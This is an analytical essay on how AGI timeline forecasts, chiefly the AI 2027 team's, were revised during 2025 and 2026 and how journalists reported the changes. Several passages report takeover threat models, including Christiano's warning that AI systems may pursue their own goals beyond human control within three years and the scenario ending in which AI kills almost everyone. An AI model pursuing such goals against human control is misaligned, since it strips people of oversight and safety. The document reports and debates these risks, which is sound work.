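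The team replied to the nanosecond problem that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings are harder for weaker systems. This is reasonable, and it explains why the example looks absurd. But the date still depends almost entirely on the doubling time and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the 10% was a guess. At 5%, the limit would be 90 months rather than 45. By August 2026 the team had come closer to titotal's view. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists disagreement over the shape of the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method, because different shapes can lead to vastly different predictions.

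### Why the December 2025 model gave later dates

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains the team's replacement model, which has three stages. The first stage ends when the Automated Coder arrives. It still extrapolates METR's time horizon, but against *effective compute* rather than calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power a company would need to train an equally capable system with the methods of some fixed year, so it rises when companies buy more chips or find better algorithms. The forecast date for the Automated Coder moves later if money, chips or researchers become scarce, and earlier if AI helps with the research.

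In the second stage, AI improves its research taste until it matches the best human researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. How long this takes depends partly on the computing power available for experiments.

The third stage is the intelligence explosion. Each improvement in AI's research taste helps it find the next one, while the remaining ideas get harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the last, and superintelligence can follow within months. If it doesn't, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more computing power.

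With median inputs, the new model put full automation of coding in 2032. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the shift of three to five years primarily to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and says these improvements changed the authors' views more than new data did. The new model estimated a smaller speedup from early AI and properly accounted for diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement in software takes more research effort than the last.

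New data mattered less, and they were ambiguous. By early December the team had raised its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 26 minutes. This implies a doubling time of about 7 months, in line with the slow long-term trend, if measured from February, when Anthropic released the model that had scored 15 minutes, but about 4 months, in line with the fast recent trend, if measured from April, when the team started its simulation at 15 minutes. The team said that GPT-5 was not the main reason for its change.

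Most of the move to later dates was therefore a correction of errors in the models. The authors would have had reason to make it even if no new AI system had appeared since April, so the later dates are not good evidence that AI progress had stalled.

Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder was later than the new model's, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had made the same adjustment in April and was glad he had. Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model.

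### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each of the scenario's numerical predictions a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories, averaged across the categories in several ways, and arrived at roughly 65%. A note from July 2026 raises this to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. Across individual predictions, the mean pace in February was 75% and the median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought averaging this way was a worse indicator and, to their credit, led with the less flattering 65%.

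The scenario fits the step from full coding automation to superintelligence into 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the dates to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

The average combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose to 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than companies in the scenario.

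Time horizons received two grades. They grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical April 2025 model run that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty graph. The first comparison is the better test of the model, but far more people looked at the graph than at the simulation code, so the second tests the forecast that most of the public saw.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. For example, they had predicted that AI agents for everyday computer tasks would appear in mid-2025 but struggle to find many users, and that specialised agents would begin to change programming. Both predictions came true. But Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and predictions this vague are easy to grade generously.

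The weakest result was on *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. Steve Newman, a blogger who follows the team's forecasts, pointed out that by the team's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that date. He objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores, data-centre construction and the like, which don't directly measure what AI can do in real work. He accepted that revenue had done better, and a team member replied that it had since exceeded the prediction.

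Newman was right about the average. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives quickly because AI speeds up AI research, and building data centres on schedule can't make up for a shortfall in that speedup. But the 17% partly reflects a correction to the starting point, so it doesn't show that uplift grew slowly during the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that uplift was behind mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its level in early 2025, which left their figures for the end of the year close to what they had originally assumed for the start.

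### Why the later model may have been too slow

Nine months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, the quantity with the worst grade had become the team's main reason for returning its forecast to 2027. The November swing in the forecast came with little warning. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* had earlier asked whether big swings could happen that way or would be visible well in advance.

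Lifland and colleagues listed possible reasons their model had failed. Some were wrong inputs, which new estimates could fix, and others were problems with the model's structure. One of their leading explanations concerned coding by systems just short of the Automated Coder. They called their analysis highly preliminary and said they could not reach strong conclusions.

The model may have underrated AI's ability to choose experiments. In the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, AI's research taste in September 2026 was usually about as good as a median researcher's, which was better than they assumed in their simplest extrapolation. They also inferred that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index had recently been raising uplift by a larger factor than before. If that continued, a model in which every point raises uplift by the same factor would underestimate uplift.

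Zvi instead blamed the forecasters for not paying enough attention. He wrote that many of November's revisions felt like people "fixing their failure to update previously", because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. But the team had reason to be cautious in August, since the companies were reporting on themselves.

The errors of 2025 and 2026 both concern how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research. The first model's code set this speedup too high. The second model set it lower, and METR's report suggests that this was too low. Forecasters still have no agreed way to measure the speedup, even for the present, so a large error in either direction can last for months.

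Finding mistakes in both directions is weak evidence against the suspicion that the team looks only for reasons to expect AGI soon, because there are few cases and critics, not the team, found the first large bug. The return to 2027 also doesn't vindicate the original model, which reached that year partly because of a bug. Once corrected, that model gave only about a 30% chance of the superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027.

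Lifland allowed for undiscovered mistakes in April 2025 by setting his date later than his model's, and the corrections that followed supported him. He did so again in December 2025 and August 2026, but if the November post is right, those two adjustments went the wrong way. Undiscovered mistakes are a good reason to widen the range of dates on both sides, but a much weaker reason to move the median unless the forecaster also has reason to think that most of them shift the date in the same direction.

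## How have other forecasters and AI company leaders changed their dates?

The *AI 2027* team published dated medians, code that outsiders could run and a list of its own errors. Few other forecasters have left such a clear record. Some have openly admitted a mistake, while others have described a change without giving the earlier number or have left an old date unrevised. The table lists six cases.

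| Forecaster | Earlier statement | Later statement | Named the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researcher | Until early 2026: about a 15% chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 | Spring 2026: a little under 30% | Yes, including the size of one error |
| Rob Wiblin, podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours | Early 2026: AI development is in a slump | About two months later: it is not | Yes, on his podcast |
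| Andrej Karpathy, programmer | October 2025: AGI is another decade away | December 2025: AI is transforming programming | He described his surprise but gave no new date for AGI |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | In his later description, a "hypothetical risk at some point in the future" | November 2026: a high risk of AI takeover within three years | Yes, in general terms |
| Anthropic | March 2025: "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | September 2025: roughly the same | No change to name by then |
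| Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy | 2020: a median near 2050 for AI that transforms the world | In a later post: earlier dates | Yes, with about five reasons |

### Open admissions

Greenblatt revised his views twice within a year. In August 2025 he published *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had taken seriously some arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, and that AI might complete eight-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than before. The length of task AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

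By the following spring, Greenblatt was moving the other way. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he almost doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, though he called such guesses unstable. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI had beaten his expectations several times in a row. He also said he had underestimated AI on software jobs that need no new ideas and whose results are cheap and easy to check. He had expected AI to complete such jobs when they were about 4 times as long as those it could manage on METR's tests, but he now put the factor at around 20 and thought a factor well above 100 was plausible.

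On a job like this, an AI system can write its own tests and revise its work until it passes them. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them. Greenblatt said he hadn't properly accounted for the two ways that easy checking helps. AI companies can train their models more easily on such tasks, and the models can check their own work as they go.

He tried this on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. With little human help, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth. On a hard AI research task, where good ideas matter more, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

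The contrast helps explain why such a large error moved his forecast by only about 15 percentage points, since little AI research consists of tasks that are easy to check. Greenblatt also estimated that on tasks picked at random inside AI companies, AI can complete tasks only a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. Combined with his factor of 20, that makes a 40- to 60-fold difference between two kinds of work that might both be called "coding".

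Greenblatt's admission is the most useful in the table because readers can see which number was wrong, by how much, and how correcting it changes the forecast. METR's November estimate for Anthropic still surprised him later.

The evidence about Wiblin is thinner. In *Daily AI Report from D.C*, Twyman writes that Wiblin decided early in 2026 that AI development was in a slump, then reversed himself on his podcast. Twyman gives Wiblin's reasons for the reversal but doesn't quote his earlier view, so it is hard to know how firmly Wiblin held it.

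Twyman mentions the *AI 2027* team's later dates as part of that period's pessimism, though they mostly reflected corrections to the team's model. The evidence that changed Wiblin's mind seems to have existed before he made his mistake. He thought the turning point was Claude Opus 4.5, which tens of thousands of programmers were already praising in December 2025.

Wiblin also pointed to METR's time horizon, whose doubling time had fallen from seven months to four. At the faster rate, task length grows 64-fold in two years instead of about 11-fold. But extrapolating fast growth can also mislead. Twyman notes that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the output of the world economy in early 2028.

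Twyman less convincingly presents Karpathy as another convert. In October 2025, Karpathy thought AGI would take another decade. In December, after trying new coding agents, he compared them to a "powerful alien tool" and said programmers were contributing less and less of the code themselves. These views are consistent if he thinks AGI requires much that coding agents lack.

### Christiano's warning

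In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He thought much of the risk lay in the later part of that period, but he saw "meaningful risk" even in the next six to twelve months. He put the chance of a takeover at about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

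Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano that month, also summarized him as seeing a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slowed down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. That forecast is about what AI could do, while the coin-flip forecast is about what it would do under a particular policy. Anyone checking whether Christiano was right will need to assess the two forecasts separately.

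Christiano was open about changing his assessment. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he told Patel that "we have moved" from a hypothetical risk to a severe one. This wording attributes the change to events, as do the lectures, where Christiano calls the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months extremely alarming. That explanation may be accurate. Zvi thought the world Christiano described was, apart from the timing, remarkably close to one he might have described in 2016.

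But a move from "hypothetical" to "severe" can't be measured. Christiano argued that no model or set of similar past cases can supply a probability here, so any number is one person's opinion. That is a fair reason to be cautious about trusting a number, but a number would still have shown how far his opinion had moved. Introducing the lectures, Wiblin said that Christiano had published little in recent years. People who knew him only through his public writing therefore saw one large change, where more frequent statements might have shown several small ones.

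Cotra gave a more hedged warning in November. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She used "naively" because she was describing the result of a simple extrapolation, which may not be her own forecast. Mother Jones also reports that Cotra and Christiano are married, so their warnings should count for less than two independent ones, though they may each have examined the evidence carefully.

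### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office in a set of recommendations that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, citing an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Such AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work independently on tasks that take days or weeks, and it could run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that this was still more or less the company's view.

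Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood post that November, tried to make the prediction testable. He thought powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research with almost no human help, at least as fast as people would
- do almost all the remote research work of any given company or laboratory in most scientific fields
- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

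If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Greenblatt would count the prediction as false. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but Anthropic and Amodei used weaker words such as "could" on other occasions, so he assumed the company's confidence was about 50%. His own estimate was about 6%.

Since mid-2027 was a long time to wait, he compressed the timeline of *AI 2027* to 60% of its length to work out what should happen earlier if Anthropic was right.

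| Date | What Greenblatt thought Anthropic's view implied |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes tasks that take them a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, and tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast, and tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research |
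| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

These checkpoints are Greenblatt's guess at what Anthropic believed, so missing one wouldn't prove the company wrong. By autumn 2026 the results were mixed. The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported is probably too high, but it is fairly close to the September figure. The company seemed further behind on getting AI to work independently. In the statement that ETV Bharat published, McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

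Zvi also quotes a calculation by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on automated research and found that near-full automation was plausible by the end of 2027, about ten months after Greenblatt's checkpoint. Early 2027 therefore still looks too soon, but probably by less than Greenblatt thought when he gave it a 6% chance, before he moved his forecast earlier.

Amodei had also predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. In November, Greenblatt thought this hadn't come true, though he found the question complicated. He also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure, because Anthropic's employees were reporting speed-ups of only 20–40% when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

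A reader of the LessWrong copy of Redwood Research's post noticed that the claim about late 2026 or early 2027 had been missing from Anthropic's posts for a while. The reader called the claim a "slightly stale" company line that hadn't been officially withdrawn, and expected Anthropic to update it or quietly drop it. That prediction was speculation, and Clark's confirmation two months earlier counts against it.

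Through much of 2025, other forecasters were moving to later dates. Anthropic could have published a short statement saying whether it still stood by its own. If it disagreed with the other forecasters, it could have explained what they were missing, and if it had come to share their doubts, people who were using its date deserved to know. Even if powerful AI does arrive in early 2027, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic kept its forecast for good reasons or neglected it.

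Greenblatt was more generous than the reader. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, and pointed out that a forecaster who says 50% should expect to be wrong often. One miss would be weak evidence against the company's judgment. But he thought it very important that the people behind the prediction admit a miss and change their views. Amodei and his colleagues may struggle to agree with critics on whether the prediction was wrong, since much of the evidence about AI research is inside the company.

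### The dispute over 2050

Critics said the dates in Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of AI safety work, were too late. The report estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the world, and when someone would be able to afford it. Cotra based the computation estimate on biological comparisons, such as the computation a person's brain performs as they grow up, the information in the genome, and all the computation performed by evolution. These comparisons give very different answers, so the final date depends heavily on how she weighted them.

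Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could take over, thought the method was worthless. By his own account, he told Cotra that neither of them knew the date and that her premises were clearly false. He added that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. He has since argued that it is better for a forecaster to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things.

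Kokotajlo found the same model useful. He replaced the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky saw this as a reason to distrust the whole approach. He argued that if the method can give 2030 as easily as 2050, forecasters must be starting with an intuition and looking for inputs that fit. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. He is in the best position to know whether his intuitions or his inputs came first, but nobody else can check.

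Cotra later published an update that moved her dates earlier. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a commenter pointed out that she had listed about five changes and that none was simply a higher estimate of how fast algorithms improve. The commenter suspected that social pressure had played a part but admitted having no proof. Several changes in the same direction could mean that the original forecast was biased toward late dates for some shared reason, or that rapid progress had affected several inputs at once.

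Critics could have this argument because Cotra had published her inputs and then said which ones she had changed. Yudkowsky had disclosed much less about his forecast, but one critic tried to reconstruct it. The critic pointed to a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan dated 2030 and a tweet about children who wouldn't live to see kindergarten. Yudkowsky had also objected strongly to dates around 2050 and hardly at all to very early ones. From this evidence, the critic inferred a median between 2028 and 2030 for AI capable of destroying humanity. If such AI arrives after 2037, which the critic thought about as likely as not, Cotra's stated forecast will have been more accurate than Yudkowsky's implied one.

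Yudkowsky's vagueness therefore didn't spare him from scrutiny, but it made the scrutiny much less effective. He can reasonably reject the reconstruction, because a bet shows which odds a person will accept, and its date doesn't have to be that person's median. He clearly committed himself only to the claim that Cotra's date was too late. AGI in either 2027 or 2049 would make that claim true, so he can hardly be proved wrong before 2050.

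A forecaster who has no estimate has good reason to say "I don't know", since an invented number can mislead people. But someone who doesn't know should be as ready to challenge early dates as late ones. Yudkowsky replied that he had long told people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". He had also disliked the title *AI 2027*, which he thought would cost Kokotajlo's team credibility once 2027 came, but he kept quiet because he didn't expect to change anything. Kokotajlo answered that the team had asked for his advice early on and would probably have chosen another title if he had complained. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake.

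### When groups of forecasters move

Many people tend to change their dates at around the same time. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (2026), Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said in January that many others had moved to later dates over the past year as they realised how "jagged" AI is, meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others. A few months later, Greenblatt moved to earlier dates, partly because of the same unevenness. He was surprised by how good AI had become at the tasks it was good at.

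By November, many people were moving to earlier dates. According to Mother Jones, those who worry about AI takeover used to place their most extreme fears perhaps a decade away, and now place them in the next few years. Most still thought such risks were more likely years away than months. Zvi agreed with the direction but worried that some people were going too far too fast, treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected when it was only possible.

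Many of these forecasters were responding to the same METR report, and some to one another, so a long list of revisions may reflect only one or two new facts. Evidence from other sources is therefore especially valuable. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data the same month and found only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a measure similar to the one behind METR's doubling. OpenAI's researchers still found AI very helpful, and many employees used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it per day. Anthropic may be accelerating faster than OpenAI, but a forecaster who made a large revision because they assumed the Anthropic figure described the whole industry has a reason to reverse part of it.

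Collecting a group's predictions in advance is a fairer way to judge it. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, published the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The table compares the median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
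|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
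| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks. They did much worse on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch calculates that revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But even if the forecasters had known this and expected revenue to triple, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

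They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. One result can't show that 30% was wrong, but the written explanations show that many forecasters hadn't expected AI to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and Epoch thinks that by the end of the year it could.

The participants were not a typical group, since the AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Within the group, people who expected such machines after 2030 predicted the year's events slightly better than people who expected them sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Cotra, whom critics had attacked for putting the date near 2050, came third.

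Forecasting next year's test scores well is therefore only weak evidence of being right about AGI. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Epoch AI thinks a crucial difference between them is how much they believe benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI, so they could expect the same scores and still disagree. Epoch also quotes Patel's observation that models have become more *impressive* at the rate people with early dates predict, but more *useful* at the rate people with late dates predict. Revenue is an exception, since it grew faster than even this group expected. By November 2026, Patel was predicting that AI would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

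## How did journalists, officials and critics take the revisions?

People outside the field noticed Kokotajlo's November 2025 post, which put AGI "around 2030". It started an argument over what readers could reasonably have concluded from the title *AI 2027*.

### The argument over the title

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated the post as breaking news in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. When the scenario came out, he had dismissed it as fiction rather than science and called the chance of events going exactly that way "very small".

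Some of his account was imprecise. He described a story in which AGI arrives in 2027 "and in short order kills us all". *AI 2027* has two endings, and AI kills almost everyone in only one of them, in 2030. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the scenario, that the team had written two endings partly because a single one might have made the team look more confident than it was. The team was less careful to avoid looking confident about the year, since it put 2027 in the title.

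Marcus also claimed that Kokotajlo was "now with me" in thinking that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. If Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, he gave AGI slightly less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2029, so the claim is defensible if taken literally. But it overstates how much he agreed with Marcus, who wrote in the same post that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 when he and Lifland published new forecasts that winter.

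Marcus's larger complaint was that the United States was building its policy and its economy around a myth. Vice President Vance had mentioned *AI 2027*. Marcus's evidence was that many of the essay's talking points had resonated in Washington, which is weak support for a claim about national policy as a whole. He blamed popular podcasts, which he said had promoted the essay and refused to let him rebut it. He had also called such scenarios useful marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, but helping a company raise money doesn't make a forecast wrong.

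Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, objected to the title. Marcus described Krishnan as angry that he had been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods".

Kokotajlo replied that 2027 had been the mode of his forecast and that his median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. He said the aim had been to show what early AGI would look like. The later date had appeared in a footnote on the front page and in interviews he gave. When someone asked whether the scenario had honestly reflected his opinions, he explained that the team had finished the draft in December 2024 and spent the next few months editing it. The draft was therefore older than his 2028 median, which he announced in February.

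All of this answers the charge that he hid a later forecast, but not the critics' strongest point, that readers remember a title and rarely open an appendix. A footnote giving a broker's median as 2028 would be little comfort to clients who had sold their shares after reading the broker's pamphlet, *Crash 2027*.

Scott Alexander gave readers fair warning that the timing was uncertain by subtitling the launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But in his summary he wrote that "we think" coding agents will set off an intelligence explosion in 2027, pass the human level around the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Anyone who stopped reading there would have thought the team simply expected this to happen.

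The team chose the year deliberately. Kokotajlo later recalled that when its members voted on a title, he ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. He now thinks the third was the only one of his three choices that would have been better than *AI 2027*. That title would also have suited the aim he described in his defence. One reader objected that the scenario spends only about seven paragraphs on superintelligence, and another thought a different title would have attracted less attention.

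The second objection is probably right, but it weakens Kokotajlo's defence. If the year attracted readers, the team could hardly expect them to ignore it later. Lifland told AXRP that the name had helped draw more attention to dates than the team expected, and that some people were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median forecast.

### The Guardian story and its copies

The team released its new model on 31 December 2025. By 7 January, *The Guardian* had run its "destruction of humanity" story and other outlets had published similar ones. TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

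eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end. The title suggests that slower progress had given people longer to prepare. But most of the change came from repairs to the team's model, and correcting a model doesn't give anyone more time than they already had.

Some of the coverage was also second-hand. Capacity's *former openai researcher pushes back agi timeline* credits "multiple outlets" and describes 2027 as the scenario's "central estimate", which many readers would take to mean the median. When several outlets repeat one report, readers can mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

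On 27 January AI Futures Project published a rebuttal, which accused five outlets of substantial errors.

| Outlet | Implied that the team was confident about 2027 | Compared an old mode with a new median or model result | Presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged |
| Daily Mirror | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged |
| The Independent | – | Alleged | Alleged |
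| The Washington Post | – | Alleged | Alleged |
| Inc. | Alleged | – | – |

Headlines are the easiest place to check the complaint about confidence. *Inc.* reported that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", but nobody on the team had predicted that, and even in the scenario's worst ending the killing happens in 2030. The *Daily Mirror* offered to reveal "exactly how long is left", although the forecast had decades of uncertainty. Editors are responsible for those headlines, but the team's own title and launch post contributed a good deal to the milder impression that it expected AGI in 2027.

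The team is mostly to blame for journalists comparing modes with medians. To report a change, they needed two comparable numbers, but the team admitted that it hadn't shown its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It didn't publish a full table of both statistics until its rebuttal, after the articles had appeared. The table below shows two fair comparisons beside the one in TechCentral.ie.

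| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Superintelligence: the scenario's date, then the date in TechCentral.ie | End of 2027 | 2034 |

Fair comparisons give a delay of one to three years, while the press comparison gives about seven. Lifland tentatively recalled that Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence may already have been 2030 when the team began writing. If so, the press comparison should have started from about 2030 rather than 2027.

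The team's own announcement also encouraged the mistake. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* opens by moving the date for full automation of coding back three to five years. A journalist who added that to 2027 would get 2030 to 2032, close to the "early 2030s" that TechCentral.ie printed. That was a reasonable way to report how the model had changed, but articles were wrong to present the model's result as Kokotajlo's opinion.

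That confusion came from the opening page of the team's site, which showed a forecast that used Lifland's settings. He explained on the podcast that the page used his settings because he was the model's first author. A note beside the graphs identified the settings as his, but the journalists missed or ignored it. The 2034 date for superintelligence appears to come from this page.

The journalists were mainly at fault, since they could have avoided the mistake by reading a label. But the team could have guessed that visitors would mistake the default settings for Kokotajlo's forecast, since he was the person the journalists were writing about. The team switched the default to his settings after the articles came out.

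The team also conceded that other people besides the journalists had struggled to follow the changes. One reader of the rebuttal thanked the team for its clarity. Another advised using a fixed term for each level of probability, because a mass audience will understand the usual terms in different ways.

### The move to earlier dates in April

The January news was a small change from what Kokotajlo was already saying in November. His forecast had moved by less than a year, from "around 2030" to December 2030. In April 2026 he made a larger change, moving his dates about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project announced that change under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and said it hoped to publish an update every quarter.

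The April change seems to have received much less attention. A short item on the small site AI Productivity, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), gave the old and new medians for both Kokotajlo and Lifland and explained what the Automated Coder is. It made clear whose forecast had moved, for which milestone and by how much, which several national newspapers had failed to do in January.

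In the same month, Observer's business feature *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) still reported that AGI would take longer than expected and that the authors now put it between 2029 and 2032. The feature may have gone to press before the April update. The range also seems to belong to a different milestone, since it matches the two men's January medians for the Automated Coder rather than for AGI.

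Observer responded to the delay by arguing that disruption was already under way, whatever the date of AGI, and saw no sign that progress was slowing. It accurately described the original claim as a judgment that AGI by 2027 was plausible, but then called 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment".

The difference in coverage may be due to journalists liking stories in which someone who predicted catastrophe backs down. The way the revisions were announced could also explain it. The January news came with a new model and an interactive website, while April's came in a routine update about a coding milestone that few readers had heard of. Measuring the gap would require a systematic count of articles, and even that wouldn't show which explanation was right.

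### A January forecast in an October article

On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, on the site Auton AI News, that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The article is useless as a source for his forecast, but it shows how a claim can become less accurate as it circulates.

The 2027 figure is mislabelled. It is Kokotajlo's old mode, the year he had considered most likely. The 2034 figure is a date for superintelligence, as Voss acknowledges a few paragraphs below the headline. Voss also cites practical limits on scaling as a reason for the change, although the team had attributed it mainly to better modelling.

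The article was also out of date. In April and again in August, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to earlier dates. Voss mentions neither change, though Kokotajlo is in the headline and the article quotes benchmark results from September 2026.

Much of the article's other evidence is also old, including a 2024 remark by the AI researcher François Chollet and a March 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The January version may persist because Kokotajlo's supposed retreat is a more useful opening for a sceptical argument than his changing his mind back would be.

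AXRP's interview with Lifland was apparently out of date when it was released on 3 August 2026. In it he puts Kokotajlo's median for AGI at about 2030, but he was evidently speaking before the April update, because he says recent AI progress might soon make him revise his dates. Unlike Voss's readers, his listeners were warned, since he told them that the dates might already be too late and where to find current ones.

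### Reactions to the return to 2027

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a post whose title, after a label for the quarter, is *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Kokotajlo repeated the claim almost word for word and added, "I am scared, sad, and angry." Lifland and colleagues were more careful in the forecast than in the title, calling the Superhuman AI Researcher "likely" and giving AGI roughly even odds.

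Ten months earlier, the same team had complained that newspapers made it sound certain about 2027. It has now put the year in another title, which is less qualified than the text. If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, critics will quote that title, and the team will have less reason to object than it had in January. The words "after all" also suggest that the original forecast was right, despite the errors in the model behind it.

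Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that such language was confusing, because some people use it as a euphemism for extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. The criticism is fair, because readers who don't know which Lifland meant can't tell what to prepare for or later judge whether the warning came true.

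Zvi thought forecasters had been slow to believe the AI companies. He argued that those who made major changes to their forecasts because of METR's report were probably wise to do so, but that this meant they had been mistaken before. He had made his own large changes earlier and only minor ones in response to the report.

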